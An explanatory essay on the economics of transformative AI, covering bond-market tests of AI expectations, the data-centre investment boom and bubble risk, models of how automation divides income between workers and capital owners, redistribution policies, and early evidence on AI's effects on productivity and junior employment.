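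The economist Robin Brooks doubts that even this effect is large. In August, he used figures on American saving and investment to argue that the budget deficit was the main cause of higher yields (*Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, 2026). He found further support when AI shares fell sharply after the November midterm elections. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the yield for the ten years starting in 2036 did not, although it should have fallen if AI had been driving it up. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only one week, and AI companies may still plan to borrow as much after their share prices fall.

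### How bond yields respond to new AI models

Another way to isolate the effect of AI is to look at how markets move in the days around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracks US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the formula, they should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth.

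The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. They were larger than chance would normally produce, and they were not due to just two or three releases. In the simplest model of bond prices, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or complete abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points.

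That interpretation is hard to accept in full. If every release had lowered expected growth by 0.05 points and nothing had reversed it, thirty releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth Americans are used to. Andrews and Farboodi themselves discuss several alternatives.

If the gains from AI went to a minority, interest rates could fall even as average income rose. Suppose AI doubles the incomes of a tenth of households and makes the rest worry about their jobs. The worried majority would save more, and the winners might save much of their gains too, both of which would push interest rates down. But the effect depends on how people expect to get a share of the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a case in which the gains go to those who already hold wealth when the technology arrives. Interest rates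 then rise beforehand as people compete for those gains.

Another explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances. Howard Kung and James Paron, writing with the newsletter thetwocents in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), point out that growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. On official American estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on benefits and similar programmes. An extra 0.1 points of growth would therefore make its debt safer. They calculate that the extra growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully believed it, lower ordinary yields by about 0.7 points.

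This could explain why yields fall on good news about AI, but only if Congress doesn't spend the extra revenue or cut taxes. Kung and his co-authors note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

A follow-up by the economist Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separates open models, which anyone can download, from closed ones, which a company keeps to itself. Andrews and Farboodi report his finding that yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. This could be because investors think open models spread the gains more widely, but other differences between the companies that release each kind could also be responsible.

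### How far to trust the interest-rate test

In the 2023 blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues wrote that low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating it. Professional investors have good reasons to correct such a mistake, but the government bond market is too large for a few people who expect explosive growth to move. Their bet might also take decades to pay off, and anyone who correctly predicted human extinction would not live to benefit.

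In February 2026 a widely read essay from the research firm Citrini described a scenario for 2028 in which AI had destroyed so many office jobs that spending collapsed. American share prices dropped soon afterwards, and some commentators blamed the essay. Halperin considers the drop a sign of how far ahead investors look. But he thinks the essay's economic reasoning was flawed, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. If investors did sell because of the essay, the episode is also a reason to doubt their judgment about AI.

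A different objection is that growth may not make people value future money less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break this link between growth and the value of future money. A person who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life might save more to afford it. The link would also disappear if people cared only about their income relative to their neighbours', since growth that enriched everyone equally would leave them no better off.

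These objections apply much less to extinction, which would remove the reason to save no matter what goods AI had invented. They also apply less to a near-certain growth explosion in which everybody becomes rich. But the bond market is of little use for a forecast to 2100, because the usual 30-year bonds mature in 2056.

### Productivity, adoption and investment

Economic statistics avoid these problems of interpretation, but they describe only the recent past. Erik Brynjolfsson's test for transformative AI is a threefold to fivefold rise in productivity growth. In February 2026 he estimated that American labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. The average over the previous decade was about 1.4% a year. But productivity can rise quickly for a year simply because firms meet extra demand before they hire more staff, so the figure is encouraging for optimists but isn't evidence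 of a trend.

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, about 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in late 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. The reported share roughly doubled later in 2025, when the bureau began asking about any business use. These figures count each firm equally, whether it is a florist who writes advertisements with a chatbot or a bank that runs its back office on AI. If the firms using AI produced a fifth of all output, and AI had made them 5% more productive, the economy would be 1% larger.

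Building data centres raises GDP at once, even if nobody makes good use of them. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. His figure covers all computers and software, not just those in data centres, and doesn't subtract imports. If a company spends $100 on servers and $60 of that pays for imports, GDP rises by only $40. Some of the money, builders and electricity would otherwise have gone to other projects.

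Growth that comes from data-centre spending lasts only as long as that spending keeps rising. If data-centre investment rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the next year, unless the new computers have begun to make people more productive.

Companies building data centres seem to expect much faster economic growth than buyers of government bonds do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports research by Jessica Wachter suggesting that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify a $1 trillion investment. That would require productivity growth of almost 12% a year over ten years, or less than 4% a year over thirty. Related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite finds that the scale of the spending,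 together with industry forecasts, implies very high expected GDP growth, with wide uncertainty.

### Who has kept the money so far

Chip makers did best in the early years of the boom. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made $73 billion in net profit on revenue of $130 billion. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Developers' sales have since grown very fast, and Halperin estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold over the previous year. But developers can have high revenue and low profit, because they have to keep paying for new chips and new models.

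AI developers have to keep lowering their prices. Stanford University's AI Index tracked the cost of using models that match the one behind the original ChatGPT on a standard exam. Processing a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $20 in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024, a fall of more than 99%. If a developer's revenue rises tenfold while its price falls by 90%, its customers are using a hundred times as much.

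Competition passes these savings on to customers. Suppose an AI system saves a law firm $100 on each contract and costs $1 to run. A developer with no rival could charge almost $100. Once a second developer offers an equally good system, each can undercut the other, and the price moves towards $1. If law firms also compete, their clients may get part of the saving.

A developer can still charge more while its model is clearly the best, but that lead may not last long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If a new model cost $1 billion to train and earned $200 million a month above its running costs until a free equivalent appeared, it would recover only $600 million of its training cost in three months. Customers who need the best model, or who trust one supplier with their data, might keep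 paying for longer.

Furman thinks AI differs from internet search, where Google could win 90% of the market, because AI customers aren't locked in. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), Furman says that when customers ask Claude how to cut their bills, it can suggest trying ChatGPT and give them a file for switching.

Several kinds of scarcity could stop prices from falling:

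- Chip makers could keep much of the gain if developers competed fiercely but all needed the same few chips, as Nvidia's profits suggest they did in 2024.
- A developer with millions of users could learn from their work in ways that a newcomer couldn't copy. An assistant that held years of a company's records would also be harder to replace than a chatbot.
- If each generation of models cost several times as much to train as the last, only two or three companies might be able to continue. The firms behind the open models might stop giving them away.

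Higher interest rates could strengthen the last of these effects, because a large company can pay for data centres from its profits while a smaller rival has to borrow. So far, however, falling prices suggest the pattern Nordhaus found for earlier innovations, in which inventors kept only a few per cent of the value.

### What users gain beyond what they pay

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to users and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI through online experiments that offered people a choice between keeping access for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. They varied the sum to work out how much people would have to be paid to give up access, and the average was $98 a month. Over twelve months and about 82 million American adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024.

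That was about 26 times OpenAI's worldwide revenue for the year and more than Nvidia's profit, but only about a third of 1% of American GDP. GDP leaves out nearly all of this value. The estimate is rough, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. It also excludes any harm to people whose work AI replaces. A freelance translator might value a chatbot at $98 a month but have lost far more than that in fees.

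### Whether the boom is a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices that future earnings cannot justify. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economist, told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble" because the companies' spending far exceeded any plausible forecast of their earnings. He added that AI might still transform productivity. Furman said that his view changes from day to day, but that he keeps his savings in a global stock fund and so is implicitly betting against a bubble.

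Rough arithmetic shows why Bernstein worries. The Korea Times op-ed puts the cost of the AI buildout at $2.4 trillion. If the equipment lasted five years on average and investors wanted a 10% return, it would have to earn about $720 billion a year after running costs. Buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, which would lower that figure, but competition among developers makes it harder to earn that much. Customers could gain more than $720 billion a year from AI even if the companies went bankrupt.

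Debt adds to the danger. The companies first paid for data centres mainly out of profits, but Bernstein notes that they now borrow much more. In The Business Times' *AI mania can't survive higher interest rates*, Ruchir Sharma argues that rising rates will end the boom. Sharma writes that every major boom of the past three centuries ended when credit tightened, and expects AI-related borrowing to exceed $600 billion in 2026, ten times the 2024 level. Lenders are already demanding much higher returns from the weakest borrowers, such as new companies that rent out AI computing power.

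An extra percentage point of interest on $600 billion is $6 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could easily afford. The effect on share prices could be much greater, because a one-point rise in the interest rate makes a dollar of profit expected in twenty years worth about 17% less today. Sharma's historical pattern is less useful than it sounds for predicting when a boom will end, since rates often rise for years beforehand and sometimes rise without ending a boom.

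A crash would do real damage, because many people's pensions depend on these shares and falling investment could cause a recession. It would also slow AI progress, because developers would have less money for chips.

But a crash would not by itself show that AI was less useful than people had thought, because share prices can fall for other reasons. Competition can make AI cheap, which is good for its users, or interest rates can rise. Rates might even rise because investors had started to expect faster growth. In November 2026, according to Brooks, investors were worried that governments would make data centres harder to build.

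Falling use of AI would be much stronger evidence against transformative change than falling share prices. Whatever happened to share prices, the case for such change would be weaker if companies cancelled their AI subscriptions even as these became cheaper, or if new models did no more than old ones despite far more computing power. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies disappeared, but people went on using the internet, and American productivity growth did not slow until the middle of the decade.

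## How automation divides income between workers and owners

Profits and share prices show which companies have gained from AI so far. Over several decades, far more money depends on how income is divided between people who live mainly on wages and people who own capital, such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. Workers now receive about 60% of American income, and automation can push that share up or down.

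When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining work, which pushes wages down. Economists call this displacement. But the machine also makes the task cheap and plentiful. Because production needs every task, this raises the value of the work people still do, an effect called complementarity. Britain's hand weavers first benefited from complementarity and later suffered displacement.

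### Why wages can rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) combines the two effects in one model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. In the model, machines take over tasks one by one, starting with those that require the least computation, and do each as well as a person. All tasks are weak links, so none can be skipped.

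Take an economy with ten machines for every worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Korinek and Suh's equations then give these results, with output and wages both set at 1 when machines can do nothing:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Wage with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 4 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 11 |
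| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 25 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 100 |
| All | 11.0 | 1 | 9% | 1 |

If there are ten machines per worker, wages are highest when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Beyond that, wages fall as the whole workforce crowds into fewer and fewer tasks. At about 91%, workers are no longer scarcer than machines, so some return to tasks that machines can also do, and every worker earns what a machine earns. If the elasticity is 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by 85%.

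The last column shows what would happen if people could build machines without limit. The remaining human tasks would become more and more valuable, and wages would rise until machines could do all of them. Real economies fall in between, because building machines takes time and saving. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

In their simulations where some tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages depend on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If it shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. The rate that Jones and Tonetti found for the past, 1.7% a year, is far below these limits. But the limits would be lower in an economy with less productive machines,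 because it would build them more slowly.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | When machines can do everything | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Grow by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Never, but many tasks soon | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

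In these projections, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI case. Wages could rise again if AI also improved technology in general, because people as well as machines would then produce more.

In the burst scenario, wages collapse even though machines never learn to do everything. Workers recover once investors have built enough machines to make human labour scarce again, but nine years is a large part of anyone's career. The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the dates are not very reliable. The main model also treats all workers as identical and able to change jobs immediately. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most workers lose out.

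### What people would earn after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the long run after AGI arrives. He assumes that computers can do any valuable work with a finite amount of computation, including physical work through the machines they control, and that computing power grows without limit. He does not estimate when either assumption might come true. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

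He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and doing research are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because if a fixed number of people did any of it alone, they would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

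Wages then depend on how much computing power a worker saves. If copying an accountant's work would take computing power that could otherwise produce $60,000 of output a year, no employer would pay her more than that, and competition between employers would bring her pay close to it. If programmers then found a way to do accounting with half the computation, and nothing else changed, her pay would fall to about $30,000. Building more computers would not raise it again, because the economy could grow without her.

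This limit also applies to supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work isn't important enough to replace. In his model, though, such work stays human only because people do it for less than the computation would cost.

As computing power grows and wages don't, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long this would take. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, eight billion people together perform about 8 × 10^25. The world's computers can perform about 10^21. Computing power would need to grow about 80,000-fold before labour's maximum share fell to half, and about eight million-fold before it fell to 1%. An eight million-fold increase would take about 60 years at 30% growth a year, or about 13 years at the recent rate for AI chips, 3.3-fold a year. AGI could therefore exist for some time before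 there was enough computing power to make human work a small part of the economy.

Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, whereas they end up far lower in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The choice of starting point may explain part of this difference. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker after AGI earns as much as one in an economy with no machines. Workers today earn more than that because production still requires labor alongside machines.

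Restrepo's argument may be weakest on work that people want a human to do. He argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, for instance through an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired. This is plausible for treatment, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a priest or a footballer, whose value depends partly on being human.

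### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply a task model to the United States up to 2030 in their September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of workers. People who lose these jobs can look for work in other occupations, but an office manager may take a long time to become an electrician.

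The three scenarios use the same equations with different assumptions about AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the economy that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
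| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper's figures for labour and capital income show who gets the extra output. If output in 2030 would have been 100 without AI, the division is:

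| Scenario | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Workers' part of the extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | |
| Modest | 101.6 | 60.4 | 41.2 | 22% |
| Substantial | 108.3 | 60.8 | 47.6 | 10% |
| Extreme | 132.4 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 1% |

In the extreme scenario, workers' and owners' incomes add up to slightly more than output because the paper calculates workers' income from wages and jobs instead of the labour share. If it used the labour share, workers' income would be slightly lower than without AI. Workers as a group get almost none of the gain by either method.

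That total combines large gains for some workers with large losses for others. Cognitive workers have 21.5% fewer jobs, at wages 11.5% lower than they would have been, so their combined pay is 31% lower. Everyone else's combined pay rises by nearly as many dollars as cognitive workers lose, because builders and electricians become relatively scarce. If employers could cut pay at once, cognitive wages would be 42% lower, but few cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, 24% of them would be unemployed.

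Average wages rise less than productivity because AI increases the demand for capital. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of the economy's tasks, and the productivity gain averages about 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying the two shows that wages could rise by about 5.4%. But the cost of renting capital rises by 4.6%, and each 1% rise lowers wages by about two-thirds of a percent, so wages rise by only about 2%.

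This makes the results depend heavily on how quickly people can build data centres and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price brings forth 3% more capital. The extreme scenario looks very different under other assumptions:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Output, compared with no AI | Average wage | Labour share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
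| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% | +32% | +10% | 45.2% | about the same |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49.1% | +17% |

The total pay column multiplies the labour share by output, so the result that workers gain nothing depends on one number that nobody has measured well. Workers should begin to gain as investors build more capital, as long as some work still needs people.

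Another simplification, leaving out how expected growth affects the return on capital, probably makes the scenario too favorable to workers. The return after depreciation rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while the economy grows by 15% a year. Expectations of such growth should push up the return much more, as well as interest rates, leaving less for wages. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this effect could raise the return substantially.

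Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, lists what the model leaves out: highly capable robots, government responses, financial crises and catastrophes. The omission of robots matters most for the division of income, because the 34% rise in other wages depends on machines not yet being able to do physical work such as wiring a house. Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario closer to a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

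Anthropic sells AI, and some of the economic model's inputs come from records of how its customers use Claude. The equations are fairly standard, so they deserve less suspicion than the assumptions about AI's ability and use.

### Who would own the machines

A falling labour share would do little harm to a family that owned an average amount of capital, but few families own that much. If capital earned all income and the richest tenth of Americans kept their 71% of the country's wealth, the other nine-tenths would share 29% of that income. If the economy were ten times as large, that 29% would still be nearly three times today's entire output, but families without savings would get none of it.

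In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would also become steadily more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty has claimed that wealth tends to accumulate in the hands of those who already have it. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because building more machines made workers scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Full automation would end this effect, so the rich could keep reinvesting without lowering their returns or raising wages.

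Suppose capital earns 10% a year after depreciation. A rich family that saves 80% of this income sees its wealth grow by 8% a year, while a poorer family that saves 20% sees its wealth grow by 2%. If the rich family starts with ten times as much wealth as the poorer one, it will have about 170 times as much after fifty years.

The example depends on the difference in saving. If both families saved the same share and earned the same return, the rich one would still have ten times as much. Heirs may also spend a fortune, give it away or divide it among many children. But in Allen's account of industrialising Britain, almost all saving came from capitalists. Full automation would make such a difference in saving more important, since people without capital could no longer catch up by earning wages.

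Land could stop machine owners from growing richer indefinitely. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land, that receives 10% of income, the return on machines falls as people build more of them, until further investment isn't worthwhile. Even with slow automation, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, because people build too few new machines to keep labour scarce. Landowners would gain instead, and could charge workers higher rents.

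Demand for human service could help workers more. If people always spent a fifth of their budgets on teachers, carers and performers they wanted to be human, some income would go to labour however good machines became. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything, if there were enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that people still wanted humans to do. But the amount workers receive depends on how much the rich spend. If owners received nearly all income and saved 80% of it, spending a fifth of the rest on human services would give workers only about 4% of total income.

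### What taxes, public ownership and basic income would change

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide so that owners can't escape it by moving their wealth. In the extreme scenario for 2030, keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly what America spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. If owners paid the full cost, they would still have almost 50% more than without AI, after accounting for wear on their capital and assuming they invested just as much.

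Owners would probably invest less if the output of their machines were taxed. While machines still need workers, having fewer machines lowers wages, so workers would in effect pay part of the tax. After full automation in Korinek and Suh's model, the number of machines no longer affects wages, but it still affects growth. Using their figures, a 20% tax on everything machines produced would reduce growth from 18% a year to 13%. After ten years, output would be less than four times its starting level instead of six times. People without capital could still be much better off if they received the tax revenue, a fifth of this smaller output, than if they received none of the larger one. A tax on land would avoid the problem because it can't reduce the amount of land.

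Compensating workers would be harder to afford if AI were less productive. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI replaces many workers but makes the work it takes over only moderately cheaper, and capital expands slowly. In this case, GDP is 7.2% higher, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario.

Public ownership would give people a share of profits directly. In the extreme scenario, a fund that held a fifth of all capital would receive nearly 7% of GDP a year after deducting the cost of wear, and its value would rise with the stock market. Its effect on who gained would depend on what the government paid for the assets. If the government bought shares at a price that already reflected AI's future profits, the sellers would keep most of the benefit. Giving each citizen a stake, often called universal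 basic capital, raises the same issue, and people could also sell their stakes.

If the government paid out 9% of GDP in the extreme scenario as an equal basic income, each of America's 270 million adults would get about $15,000 a year. That would transform the life of somebody with no income, but would replace only a small part of a laid-off lawyer's salary. Much of the money would also go to people whose pay had risen, such as electricians. The effect would also depend on how the government raised the money, because a tax on wages would mostly move income from some workers to others.

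Governments could also try to influence which technologies companies develop. In his June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek recommends favouring technologies that raise the pay of the lowest earners, because taxing and redistributing income has its own costs. He adds that this approach becomes less effective as labour's role in the economy shrinks. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could also benefit workers considerably, but that the economy would lose a growing fraction of its potential output.

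Existing government programmes would share less of the gain than one might expect. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a moderate case in which AI makes the American economy 16% larger after thirty years. Federal debt would then be lower by 39% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the improvement would come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Tax revenue would hardly rise as a share of GDP. Congress has usually let much of its other spending grow with the economy. If it did so again, more people would share in the gain, but the debt would fall by less.

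## Which workers have gained so far

Researchers study the effects of existing AI tools, which do far less than the machines in models of full automation, in two ways. In experiments and staged rollouts, they compare the output of workers given AI with that of workers without it. They also use employment records to track whom employers hire once the tools are available, and what they pay. In the experiments, beginners have mostly gained more than experienced workers, but some of the employment data suggest that beginners are losing out.

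### Who gets more done with AI

The best-known rollout gave 5,172 customer-support agents an early AI assistant that suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with the assistant. The gain was 30–34% for novice or less skilled agents and very small for the most experienced, according to the review of earlier work in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Social Europe reports that agents with two months' experience did about as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it.

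The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it could pass their methods on to beginners. The best agents had little to learn from it. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that they became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the weakest customer-service agents improved most, while the top performers took longer to respond and gave worse service. The tool may have disrupted routines that already worked well.

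These studies compare people whom an employer has already selected for the same job. Cruces and his co-authors wanted a wider range of education, so they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025 and gave some of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to work out the cause from several documents and reply with a solution.

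Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in every group, the average more educated participant would have outscored 71% of the less educated without AI, but only 56% with it. Both groups did better with AI, and the gap narrowed because the less educated improved more. But the exercise took about twenty minutes and gave participants all the information they needed, which few jobs do.

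Part of the gap returned when participants answered follow-up questions without AI. Heavy users of the assistant had done well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. *When AI performs, what remains?* also describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the seniors who had used it still had an advantage, but the juniors who had used it, on average, did not.

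### When experts gain more

Some studies have found that AI widens gaps between workers. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. They also cite an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Those whose businesses had been doing well made more money, those who had been struggling made less, and the average hardly changed.

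*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that the results conflict because AI helps weaker workers most when it supplies expertise they lack or gives reliably good answers, and least when they have to judge the answers themselves. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to decide which parts to follow. In an experiment with 758 consultants, AI helped weaker consultants more than stronger ones on tasks it could do well. On a task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

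If this explanation is right, expertise should matter more as people hand longer tasks to AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. There is some evidence of this in programming. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports a finding by Sarkar that experienced developers accept more of what agents produce and get results closer to what they intended. The pattern reverses with older tools that only complete a line of code.

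Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The professionals had half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. Without correction, the agent created a measure of leaving from some of the data and then "predicted" it from the same data, which gave high but meaningless accuracy. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error.

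Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but were also more likely to hand in invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked what the agent did, so they tended to finish less. An employer who counted completed work would have thought the novices gained most. The study had only 20 participants, too few to measure the size of any effect, and is presented as a source of hypotheses.

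Gains from AI may depend on skill at using it as well as knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants studied a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at getting useful answers out of the AI and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants a map of the main concepts reduced the differences.

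People are also poor judges of their own gains. Ma and her co-authors cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%. Most experiments so far have tested chatbots or code completion. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found no study in the economic literature it reviewed that separated agents from these older tools, so the strong results for beginners may not carry over to current systems.

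### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, using records from ADP, an American payroll company. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

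Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed those they had. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

This age pattern is consistent with AI having absorbed textbook knowledge from written sources but less of the knowledge that comes from years of practice. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after late 2022, which fits the arrival of ChatGPT but also fits anything else that has hurt young office workers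 since then.

They tested several rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between them:

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
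| All three | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Education makes the biggest difference, which has two possible explanations. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case AI explains less of their difficulty. Or graduates may be struggling because AI is good at exactly what universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

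Remote work is a more contested explanation. New staff are harder to train and supervise when everyone works from home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that it accounts for little, even when they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Remote work also can't easily explain why young workers have done worse in jobs exposed to AI that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

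The ADP figures may also exaggerate the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 that gap was 13 points in ADP's records, but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The decline in entry-level office jobs is therefore fairly well established, but its size across the whole economy remains uncertain.

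### Whether employers that use AI hire fewer beginners

A measure of exposure shows what AI could do in an occupation, but not which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses better data from Denmark, linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official records of jobs and pay.

Denmark also had fewer early-career workers in several of these occupations, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut back more than others. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the estimates suggest that doing so lowered their share of early-career workers by at most a third of a percentage point. Across all workplaces, AI would therefore account for at most 0.14 points of the total fall of 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

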